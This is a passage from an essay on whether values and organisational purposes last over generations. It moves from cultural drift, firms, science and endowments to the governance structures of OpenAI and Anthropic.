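These studies compare societies at about the same time, so they do not directly show that values were stable. But many of these societies had little contact with each other for thousands of years, so the values they all share are probably old, or arise wherever people live together.

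The moral rules are constant partly because they are described so generally. Slaveholders and abolitionists could both say that people should help their group, while disagreeing about who belonged to it. Stigler and Becker's tastes are constant for much the same reason. Bowles quotes psychologists who say that people are born disliking pain and bitter tastes and liking sweetness and some kinds of touch, but acquire almost all their other likes and dislikes.

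The studies of immigrants' children, Greenland villagers and school laws found changes in learned values, such as how much to trust strangers, whether to obey one's elders and whether to practise a religion. None of the studies of churches, markets or schools found that an institution had removed a core motive such as hunger, attachment to one's children or the wish for other people's respect, but none looked for such a change. The evidence that core motives have lasted therefore comes mainly from their presence in every known society.

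The premise that values stayed the same is therefore plausible for core motives but false for learned values. Core motives alone do not determine what a powerful society will do, since the people who ran the Atlantic slave trade and the people who ended it shared motives such as hunger and love for their children.

### Drift or progress?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that learned values could change for the worse. He compares cultures with species, which stay well adapted because they vary and the badly adapted ones die out. A few centuries ago the world had thousands of peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs suffered for them through famine, war and disease. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few very large cultures, and wealth and peace protect these from the consequences of their mistakes. Meanwhile people admire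 reformers who change values, so values change quickly with little to correct them. Companies often lose their original purpose too, but better-run rivals can replace them. Hanson's main example of harmful cultural change is the fall in birth rates, which are now too low in much of the world to maintain the population.

A simple calculation illustrates the risk. Suppose average values shift by a tenth of a standard deviation each generation, in a random direction. Random shifts partly cancel out, so after *n* generations the typical distance from the start is 0.1 × √*n* standard deviations. After 25 generations, or about 700 years, that is half a standard deviation. If every shift goes the same way, the distance is 2.5 standard deviations, and hardly anyone would still hold the original average view. Selection limits both kinds of change if cultures that stray too far die out or copy their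 neighbours.

Hanson's argument is hard to test, because there are so few large cultures to compare and it may take centuries to see whether a value does harm. Other possible harms are easier to study. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents*, which covers 70 countries over three decades, found that raising children to be independent was more often linked with anxiety in Western, rich, democratic countries, but found no such link in the rest of the world. Even in the West, the link may not be causal.

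Other writers, such as the philosopher Michael Huemer, regard much of the same change as progress. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Huemer argues that societies with very different histories have turned against slavery, cruel punishments and the subjection of women. He thinks random drift would have sent them in different directions, so the best explanation is that people gradually recognised moral truths. But cultures can also change in the same direction because they trade with and copy each other.

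A more modest defence, which doesn't rely on moral truths, is that people today would still prefer their own values to their ancestors' after careful reflection. That is surely true of slavery, but a culture whose values had drifted badly would probably approve of itself too. A stricter test is whether the ancestors would have accepted the change if they had known what their descendants know. The abolition of slavery might pass, because many abolitionists argued from Christian beliefs that slaveholders shared, and publicised conditions on slave ships that most people had never seen. The decline in religion that Hungerman traced to schooling would probably fail, because a devout farmer would have seen it as a loss if his great-grandchildren gave up the faith, even if they sincerely approved of their own choice.

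## Companies and organised science since 1600

Much of the power people have gained since 1600 belongs to organisations. No one person can build an airliner or run a national electricity grid, but thousands of people with ordinary abilities can do either together. A company can outlive its founders and act as a single body for centuries. A company that kept its aims would therefore be a better example than any person of an agent that grew powerful over many generations.

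### Ten men and 48,000 pins

In "Of the Division of Labor", the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a small pin factory he had visited, where ten men split the work into about eighteen operations. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and even putting the pins into paper was a separate job. Together they could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not make 20 in a day and might not make one, so the factory made each man at least 240 times as productive.

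The comparison overstates the gain from dividing labour, because the man working alone also lacks training and machines. Smith's figures for nails better show the effect of practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 a day, while boys who had only ever made nails could make more than 2,300. Each boy made whole nails, so specialising in one product raised output roughly eight to twelve times even though nobody split the work into steps.

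Smith also credited the time workers save by not switching tasks, and the machines they invent when they concentrate on one step. He gave the example of a boy who tied a string to the valve of an early steam engine so that it would open and shut by itself while he played with his friends. Edwin Cannan, who edited the book in 1904, thought the story largely mythical.

Machines amplify a worker's ability from outside, while practice changes the worker. Adam Smith feared that practice did harm as well as good. In *The Wealth of Nations*, he wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". He had no measurements to support this, but it is a reminder that a factory can become more capable while its workers become less so.

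### Prices and managers

Smith also listed the people who help to make a labourer's woollen coat, including the shepherd, the dyer, the sailors who fetch the dyes and the miners who dig ore for the shepherd's shears. Hardly any of them know each other, and nobody directs them all.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explained how prices help people work together. He imagined that tin becomes scarce, either because a mine closes or because someone finds a new use for it. The price rises, so people use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, and the people who use those adjust too. Hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarce. Hayek compared prices to a telecommunications system and said they solve the problem of using resources "beyond the span of the control of any one mind".

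A central planner would have trouble doing the same, because much of the relevant knowledge is local and soon out of date. A shipper may know that a ship is about to sail half empty, for example, but that fact is useless by the time it appears in a table of statistics. Hayek conceded that people's adjustments to prices are never perfect. Prices also leave out costs that nobody is charged for, such as the harm that factory smoke does to the neighbours.

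Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist because coordinating people through prices has costs. People have to find out the prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. If Smith's pin-makers had been eighteen independent traders, each batch of pins would have changed hands seventeen times, and the traders could have haggled each time. An employer replaces these bargains with one contract, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer cannot yet tell what work will need doing. A worker who moves to another department, for example, usually does so on a manager's instruction, without any change in price.

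Coase thought that managing has costs, as trading does, and that this is why one giant company doesn't run everything. Managers make more mistakes as they take on more activities, especially activities that differ from one another or are far apart. A company therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market. The telephone could make companies larger or smaller, depending on whether it reduced the cost of managing more than the cost of trading.

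Coase did not measure these costs, so one can explain a company of any size after the fact by assuming costs that fit. Oliver Williamson later made the theory easier to test. He predicted that companies will tend to do work themselves when it needs equipment that is of little use for other customers, because a supplier who bought that equipment would have little bargaining power with the customer.

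### Money from strangers

A partnership normally ended when a partner died or wanted his money back, which made it a poor way to pay for anything that took decades. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, raised about 6.4 million guilders from the public. Its charter promised investors a chance to withdraw after ten years, but the government let the company keep the money. Investors who wanted to leave had to sell their shares to someone else, so the company's capital stayed intact. The company could then build ships, warehouses and forts that would pay off only after many years. It could also wage war, and in 1621 its forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to control the trade in nutmeg.

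Limited liability made it safer to invest in strangers' businesses. In Britain, shareholders in most companies without a special charter were personally responsible for the company's debts until an act of 1855. If such a company failed owing £50,000, creditors could pursue the richest shareholder for all of it, so a rich person needed to know who the other shareholders were and how much they owned. With limited liability, someone who has paid for £100 of shares can lose only £100, so they can put small sums into ten companies without investigating any of them closely. But creditors bear more of the risk, and shareholders have less reason to watch what the managers do.

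### How science became an institution

Before there were scientific journals, a discoverer had good reason to keep a finding secret, because a rival could take the credit. In 1610 Galileo announced an odd observation of Saturn by sending out a scrambled string of letters, which he could unscramble later to prove he had been first. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke did the same with his law of springs.

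Journals gave scientists who wanted fame a better reason to share their results. The first two appeared within months of each other in 1665, the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London. Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, started the *Philosophical Transactions* and recorded the date on which he received a letter, so an author could secure credit for a discovery by making it public. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that recognition for being first is the main reward science offers, which would explain why scientists quarrel so bitterly over it.

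Researchers also have to publish their methods. Robert Boyle described his air-pump experiments of the 1650s and 1660s, including the failures, in enough detail that readers could picture them and in principle repeat them. Someone who repeats an experiment does not have to trust the person who first did it. But researchers have little reason to repeat each other's work, because credit goes mainly to whoever is first. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported on its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. Some of the repeats may have failed because they used different methods or too few participants, but most of the original effects were probably smaller than reported.

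Companies began hiring researchers in the late nineteenth century. German dye makers employed large numbers of chemists, and Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876. General Electric opened one in 1900, where William Coolidge and Irving Langmuir developed gas-filled bulbs with tungsten filaments. These gave about three times as much light for the same electricity as the carbon bulbs of 1900. An industrial laboratory can keep specialists on one problem for years and pass the answer to the company's own factories. The company can then keep the answer secret or patent it, which requires publishing a description in return for a temporary monopoly.

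### The cost of talking to each other

People who work together have to communicate, and the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of people. Each of *n* people can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of links is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Newcomers also need training, which takes time from people who already understand the work.

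Suppose everyone in a team works 40 hours a week and every pair has to talk for half an hour a week.

| People | Links | Hours each person spends talking | Hours left for work, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 190 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 29.5 | 630 |
| 81 | 3,240 | 40 | 0 |

The team gets the most done with about 40 people, and a team of 81 does nothing except talk. No real team would behave like this, because people would talk less or reorganise. If the 81 split into nine teams of nine, each with a leader, and only the leaders talk across teams, the number of links falls from 3,240 to 360, which frees 2,880 hours a week. But a message between members of different teams then has to pass through two leaders, who may misunderstand it or have reasons to change it.

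The pin factory hardly had this problem, since each worker mostly needed the half-finished pins from the one before. Coordinating through prices avoids it even more completely. Research and design are harder to divide, because a decision about one part often affects several others.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World team chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. By the usual rating formula, an ordinary club player would expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against Kasparov. The World lasted 62 moves before it lost, and Kasparov said he had put more effort into the game than into any other.

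Fifty thousand people form about 1.25 billion possible pairs, so they could not all have discussed the game with one another as equals. Four strong young players suggested moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected and organised analysis from the public message board. Much of the World team's strength came from this arrangement.

The game illustrates pooling well but is poor evidence of how much it helps. Many participants used chess programs, so it did not test human minds alone, and Kasparov admitted to reading the message board. The result also does not show how strong the World was. If half of all games between equal players are drawn, a team exactly as good as Kasparov would still lose one game in four. Better evidence would require many games, with teams of different sizes and some teams without advisers or computers.

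### The burden of knowledge

Organisations can store knowledge in files and machines, but researchers still have to learn enough of it to add something new. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones called this the *burden of knowledge*. As knowledge accumulates, people must either study for longer or learn a narrower field. Longer study leaves less time for research. Someone who reaches the frontier at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years, and reaching it at 30 cuts that by an eighth. If people learn narrower fields, solving a problem takes more of them, and they have to communicate with each other.

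Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams, as the theory predicts. Other causes could contribute, such as laboratory equipment that only a large group can afford. New knowledge sometimes reduces how much people have to learn. Chemists no longer need to master the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and students can learn from textbooks in weeks what took decades to discover.

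### More researchers for the same progress

If research is getting harder, it should take more people to keep up the same rate of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple definition:

research productivity = percentage growth per year / number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. That rate held steady from 1971 to 2014 while the estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its former level, or by 6.8% a year.

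The estimated fall in the chip industry's research productivity depends on whose research is counted. It is 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure and 26-fold on the broadest. Counting only Intel's research gives 347-fold, but Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth. Across the whole American economy, research effort has risen an estimated 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen an estimated 41-fold. The second figure is larger because growth in the economy's productivity also slowed.

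Hutcheson (2025) wrote in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of a given area of silicon wafer is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If so, packing transistors more tightly no longer makes each one cheaper.

The definition counts a steady percentage gain as a steady supply of ideas, but economists dispute whether progress should be expected to work that way. It also treats growth as depending only on ideas. A seed company might breed better corn every year, but if farmers did not buy the seed, yields would stagnate and the researchers would look unproductive.

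*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counted ideas separately from growth. It matched patents to American companies of every size and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a company that spent 10% more on research tended to get about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it tended to get about 4.8% more. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the growth that patents do not explain.

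Patents are easier to count than ideas, but companies might have begun to patent smaller ideas. Fort and colleagues addressed this possibility partly by counting breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Fort and colleagues accept that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might have become harder to find.

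In *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang suggest a way to reconcile the two results. They studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and concluded that research had become better at raising a company's productivity, but that new ideas also made competitors' technology obsolete sooner. One company's gain would then be partly another's loss, and the whole economy could grow slowly even though research was working well for individual companies.

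The evidence that research productivity has fallen is strong for chips but uncertain for the economy as a whole. Both sides of the debate agree that research spending has grown enormously, and neither suggests that researchers have become less able. In the chip industry, at least, progress continued because companies paid for many more researchers. Henrich's model of skill has a similar pattern, in which each doubling of the number of learners raises skill by the same amount.

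### Whose aims an organisation pursues

People who own a company rarely run it themselves. Smith distrusted joint-stock companies for this reason, arguing in pages he added to *The Wealth of Nations* in 1784 that directors would never look after other people's money as carefully as partners look after their own. Economists now call this the *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to pursue your aims instead of their own.

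Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) how far control of companies had moved away from their owners. They judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T held less than 1%. A shareholder of that size who investigated the managers would pay the full cost and receive less than 1% of the benefit. Later research found that families or governments control many large companies outside the United States and Britain.

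*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, explains how managers' incentives change when they own only part of a company. Suppose a private jet would cost a company $1 million and is worth $300,000 to its manager. A manager who owns the whole company will not buy it, but one who owns 10% bears only $100,000 of the cost and so gains $200,000, while the other shareholders pay $900,000. Jensen and Meckling argued that investors expect this and pay less for the shares. A founder who sells 90% of a company therefore gets a lower price because of jets the company might buy later, and has a reason to accept auditors and contracts that limit a manager's freedom. Jensen and Meckling defined *agency costs* as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the loss that remains.

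Better incentives reduce these costs but cannot eliminate them. A manager who owned the entire company would have no conflict with other shareholders, but would have to be rich enough to buy it and willing to risk everything on it. Most companies grew large because they did not need such a person.

An organisation can also act against its members' judgment even when everyone in it is honest. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed cases like this one. Three directors agree that their company should build a factory only if demand will grow and the company can afford the loan.

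| Director | Will demand grow? | Can the company afford the loan? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the three directors vote on whether to build the factory, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on the two questions separately and follow the answers, they build it. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore change the decision without changing anyone's opinion.

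An organisation's aims depend on what its members want, but also on its voting rules, its incentives and who has the power to change them. That is partly why founders have often tried to fix a purpose in law. A company may behave the same way after replacing every employee if the newcomers face the same rules and rewards. Changing how it pays its managers might change its behaviour within a year, even if nobody's values change.

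## How founders tried to fix an institution's purpose, from medieval endowments to AI companies

People who found a school, charity or company usually know that others will eventually run it, and many have tried to bind their successors by law. They feared what researchers call *mission drift*, an organisation's gradual departure from its original purpose. Most societies let their values change without much resistance, so these founders' attempts are a better test of whether a long-lived agent can keep its goals when someone tries hard to preserve them.

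### Gifts meant to last for ever

The oldest common device is the endowment, a gift of land or money whose income pays for some purpose indefinitely. In medieval England, rich people endowed chantries, where priests said masses for the founder's soul. Founders guarded against lazy priests by listing their duties in detail, but they could not guard against a change in the national religion. In 1547 the Protestant government of Edward VI condemned such prayers as superstition and took the property of more than 2,000 chantries.

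The Islamic equivalent, the *waqf*, paid for schools, fountains and soup kitchens across the Middle East for over a thousand years. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001) explains it as a bargain between rulers and property owners. Rulers could seize a rich family's wealth fairly easily, but they hesitated to touch property dedicated to a sacred purpose. An owner who turned shops into a waqf could manage it himself, draw a salary and pass the job to his children. In return, he provided a service that the ruler did not have to pay for.

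The bargain depended on making the gift irrevocable, so in principle the manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly. If the deed listed a school's staff, the manager had no clear right to hire anyone else. Small waqfs generally could not pool their income unless their founders had allowed it. The rules were too rigid to allow open reform, but according to Kuran, people often evaded them quietly, which eroded the system's legitimacy.

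Historians disagree about how far this rigidity explains the decline of the waqf. Yaqeen Institute's *Financing Kindness as a Society* emphasises that new nation-states took over the endowments from about the mid-nineteenth century and deliberately destroyed some of them. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that wants an endowment's land has a reason to call its purpose obsolete. In Iran, endowments survived without reform, and Jafar-Shaghaghi (2013) argues that they no longer deliver public goods but still hold a vast amount of property, which leaves the private economy short of resources.

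### Turgot's objection and the courts' remedy

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who later ran France's finances, attacked perpetual endowments in a 1757 *Encyclopédie* article, translated in *Encyclopedic Liberty*. He judged them only by their usefulness to the public. As *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* explains, he thought they locked up capital that could have been invested productively, and that their charity encouraged idleness.

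Turgot also argued that founders cannot pass on their enthusiasm, so later managers treat the work as a routine job. He thought even a well-run foundation could outlive its usefulness, and wrote that Europe was still full of leper hospitals although leprosy had long since disappeared. He compared old foundations to tombs, which people would have to dig up to grow food if everyone who had ever lived had kept one.

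He concluded that governments were entitled to abolish old foundations, and recommended that citizens pay for good works by subscription instead. Subscribers can stop paying when a project is no longer useful, but they can also lose interest in a useful one. Governments may not be good judges of usefulness either. French revolutionaries nationalised church property in 1789 and later hospital endowments, which left many hospitals short of money.

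English courts developed a more cautious remedy called *cy-près*, from the old French for "as near as possible". If a charitable purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal, a court can redirect the money to a similar one. For example, the Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson died in 1861 and left $10,000 for campaigning against slavery and $2,000 for helping fugitive slaves. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, while lawyers were still arguing about the will. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to people freed from slavery, a use Jackson would almost certainly have approved.

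Courts are much less willing to redirect money just because it could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million for charity in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. After a takeover, the shares were worth several hundred million dollars. The foundation that managed the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a court refused because the money could still be spent in Marin. Cy-près therefore protects a founder's wishes well, even when they have become wasteful.

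### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin planned further ahead than almost any other founder. In 1789 he added a section to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. After 100 years each city would spend most of the fund on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He calculated the first stage as

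£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £131,000

The results after the first 100 years fell short of his forecast, especially in Philadelphia. The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate of his time, about $4.44 to the pound.

| Fund | Value after about 100 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin's forecast | about $580,000 | 5% |
| Boston | about $391,000 | 4.6% |
| Philadelphia | about $90,000 | 3.1% |

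Boston's fund grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than Philadelphia's and ended up more than four times as large. But Boston had largely abandoned the loans. As factories replaced apprenticeships, few young craftsmen qualified, and the managers put most of the money into an insurance company that paid interest. Boston later used much of its first payout to build a technical school, which was at least close to Franklin's aim of helping young workers.

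The kind of borrower Franklin wanted to help had nearly disappeared within a century, but his plan stayed in place for another hundred years. When the funds ended in 1990, Boston's held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million.

### A cure, a resignation and a picture collection

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for Jonas Salk's research on a vaccine, which the United States licensed in 1955. American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. Instead of closing, the charity turned to birth defects in 1958 and later to premature birth. The sociologist David Sills, who had studied its volunteers, predicted in 1957 that it would find a new cause, partly because many of them valued working together as much as fighting polio.

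The change looks like a good use of an experienced organisation. But an organisation that finds a new purpose whenever it achieves the old one is preserving itself, and nobody had asked whether the original donors would have chosen to fund work on birth defects.

The Ford family objected to what later leaders of the Ford Foundation did with it. Edsel Ford set up the foundation in 1936 for scientific, educational and charitable purposes, and it later received most of the Ford Motor Company's shares. His son, Henry Ford II, resigned from its board in December 1976 after 33 years. In his letter he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was hard to find any recognition of this in its work. The foundation had given large sums to civil rights groups and public-interest lawyers.

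The Ford Foundation had not broken its charter, which was broad enough to cover almost any public good. The Ford family had also given up most of its influence as new trustees joined and the foundation sold its Ford shares. Edsel Ford and his father Henry had apparently cared more about keeping control of Ford Motor Company and avoiding inheritance tax than about defining a charitable mission.

Albert Barnes, who had grown rich from an antiseptic, created a foundation in Merion, near Philadelphia, in 1922 to teach people how to look at art. He arranged the paintings himself to illustrate his lessons. Under his terms, the trustees could not lend, sell or even move a picture after his death, and they could invest only in very safe bonds. After he died in 1951, inflation reduced the value of the bonds.

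By the 1990s the Barnes Foundation was short of money, partly because of Barnes's strict investment rule. Three large charities offered to help it raise $150 million if it moved to central Philadelphia and expanded its board from five trustees to fifteen. A judge allowed this in December 2004. Critics thought the foundation could have stayed in Merion by selling minor works that it did not display. The new building opened in 2012. It reproduces the old rooms and keeps every painting in its original position, but the changes overrode Barnes's choice of location and his arrangements for control.

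### Why organisations leave their purpose

The Barnes and Ford foundations changed for different reasons, and sociologists have theories about both. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels asked why Germany's Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for democracy, was not very democratic itself. Thousands of members cannot negotiate or run a newspaper together, so they appoint officials. The officials learn skills that ordinary members lack, and control the party's money and information. They also depend on the party for their living, so they become reluctant to risk the party for its principles. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy". In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund Germany's war effort, although they had long opposed war.

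The "law" of oligarchy has exceptions. Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues showed in *Union Democracy* (1956) that the American printers' union had two permanent parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Oligarchy is better understood as a strong tendency that rival factions can hold back.

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that officials trained to follow rules can come to treat the rules as the goal. His example was Bernt Balchen, who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Immigration officials held that Balchen could not become an American citizen because his time in Antarctica had broken the continuous residence the law required. Founders who write detailed rules to prevent drift make this problem more likely. Barnes meant his rule about bonds to keep his gallery safe, but trustees impoverished the gallery by obeying it.

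Economists and management researchers have studied a third source of change, dependence on funders. Microfinance lenders, for instance, began by making small loans to poor people whom banks had rejected, and many later sought commercial investors. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started as a charity, sold shares to the public in 2007 while charging borrowers interest of more than 80% a year. Its defenders argued that profits had let it reach far more borrowers. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010) studied lenders in 74 countries and found that the average loan had not grown over time, which suggests that lenders were not abandoning the poor. But lenders with higher average profits tended to make larger loans.

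These causes call for different precautions. Choosing successors carefully might have satisfied Henry Ford II, but it would not have helped the March of Dimes decide what to do once polio was no longer a major threat. A large endowment protects an organisation from its funders, but it lets the organisation continue when nobody wants what it does.

### How long rules last

National constitutions are the best-studied attempts to bind successors. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that constitutions written since 1789 have had a median lifespan of 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead by then.

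If half of all constitutions failed in every 19-year period, the proportion surviving for 200 years would be

0.5^(200/19) ≈ 0.0007

or about one in 1,500. The risk is not really that constant, since wars and revolutions destroy many constitutions at once, and the American one has already lasted far longer than 200 years. Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions tended to last longer when they were easier to amend, when more groups had a part in them, and when they were more detailed. The finding about detail seems to conflict with Barnes's experience, but a detailed text that people can amend is very different from one that they cannot.

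Company founders can also give a controlling share to a foundation. Foundations own many large Danish companies. The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues found that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survived for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Part of this gap probably exists because few people set up a foundation to own a struggling business. A company can also survive without keeping its purpose, though a foundation with most of the votes can at least prevent a takeover.

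The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it later came to own his brewery. The foundation's charter required it to hold at least 51% of the shares. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule to at least 51% of the votes, so that the brewery could sell more shares to pay for a large takeover. The foundation still funds research and controls Carlsberg.

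Control over appointments and votes has generally lasted better than instructions about how to do the work. Carlsberg's foundation gave up part of its shareholding to keep its majority of votes, while Franklin's loans and Barnes's investment rule became impractical within decades. But control lasts because it leaves decisions to successors, who may pursue the purpose in ways the founder would have disliked.

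### OpenAI's change of form

AI companies have recently faced the same choices with much larger sums. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity. Donations could not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

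OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had a clear legal right to remove him, but the company depended on its staff and on Microsoft's money and computers. Many employees also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares.

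OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to reduce the nonprofit's role, but retreated in May 2025 after objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. It completed a compromise in October 2025. The business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%. The compromise also removed the caps on profit.

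There were arguments for the change. OpenAI could hardly have competed with Google on donations alone. The foundation became one of the richest charities in the world and kept the formal power to appoint directors. The attorneys general also obtained a condition that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

One objection to the change is that OpenAI's foundation gave up most of its claim on the very large profits that the caps were designed to capture, though it may receive more shares if the company's value rises enough. Another is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company at the time, which makes independent supervision difficult. OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose. Its tax return for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for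 2024 omitted "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the new structure in place but did not settle whether the company had drifted from its original purpose, a broader question than whether Musk was entitled to compensation.

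### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It was a public benefit corporation from early on and never had a nonprofit parent. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust is meant to give directors the right incentives when their decisions could have effects "far beyond Anthropic".

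*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan for Anthropic's trust to gain power gradually. The trust would choose one of the company's five directors at first, and three after some time had passed or the company had raised enough money. It is a *purpose trust*, so its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose instead of to benefit particular people, as with the old endowments.

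Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the share sales brought it nearly $118 billion before expenses, according to Anthropic (2026). To keep investors from taking control, it separated voting power from financial ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
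|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders | together 49.9% of the general vote | yes |
| F | a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| T | the trust | elects a majority of the board | no |
| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | almost none | yes |
| E | employees other than the founders | a few limited matters | no |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote elects three of the company's seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The founders can outvote all the ordinary shareholders together, but their share does not let them choose most of the board.

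The founders' control does not depend on their wealth, so each can keep their pledge to give away 80% of their stake (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*) without losing any say over the 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share follows the public shareholders' vote. The special share disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

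This structure addresses one of the problems that OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Public shareholders cannot remove the directors, and the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. Supporters can also argue that the founders chose the mission and are likely to understand it better than people who first invested in November 2026.

Critics doubt that the trust has enough power to resist the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair runs a global health charity, and the other trustees are a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily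 management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors.

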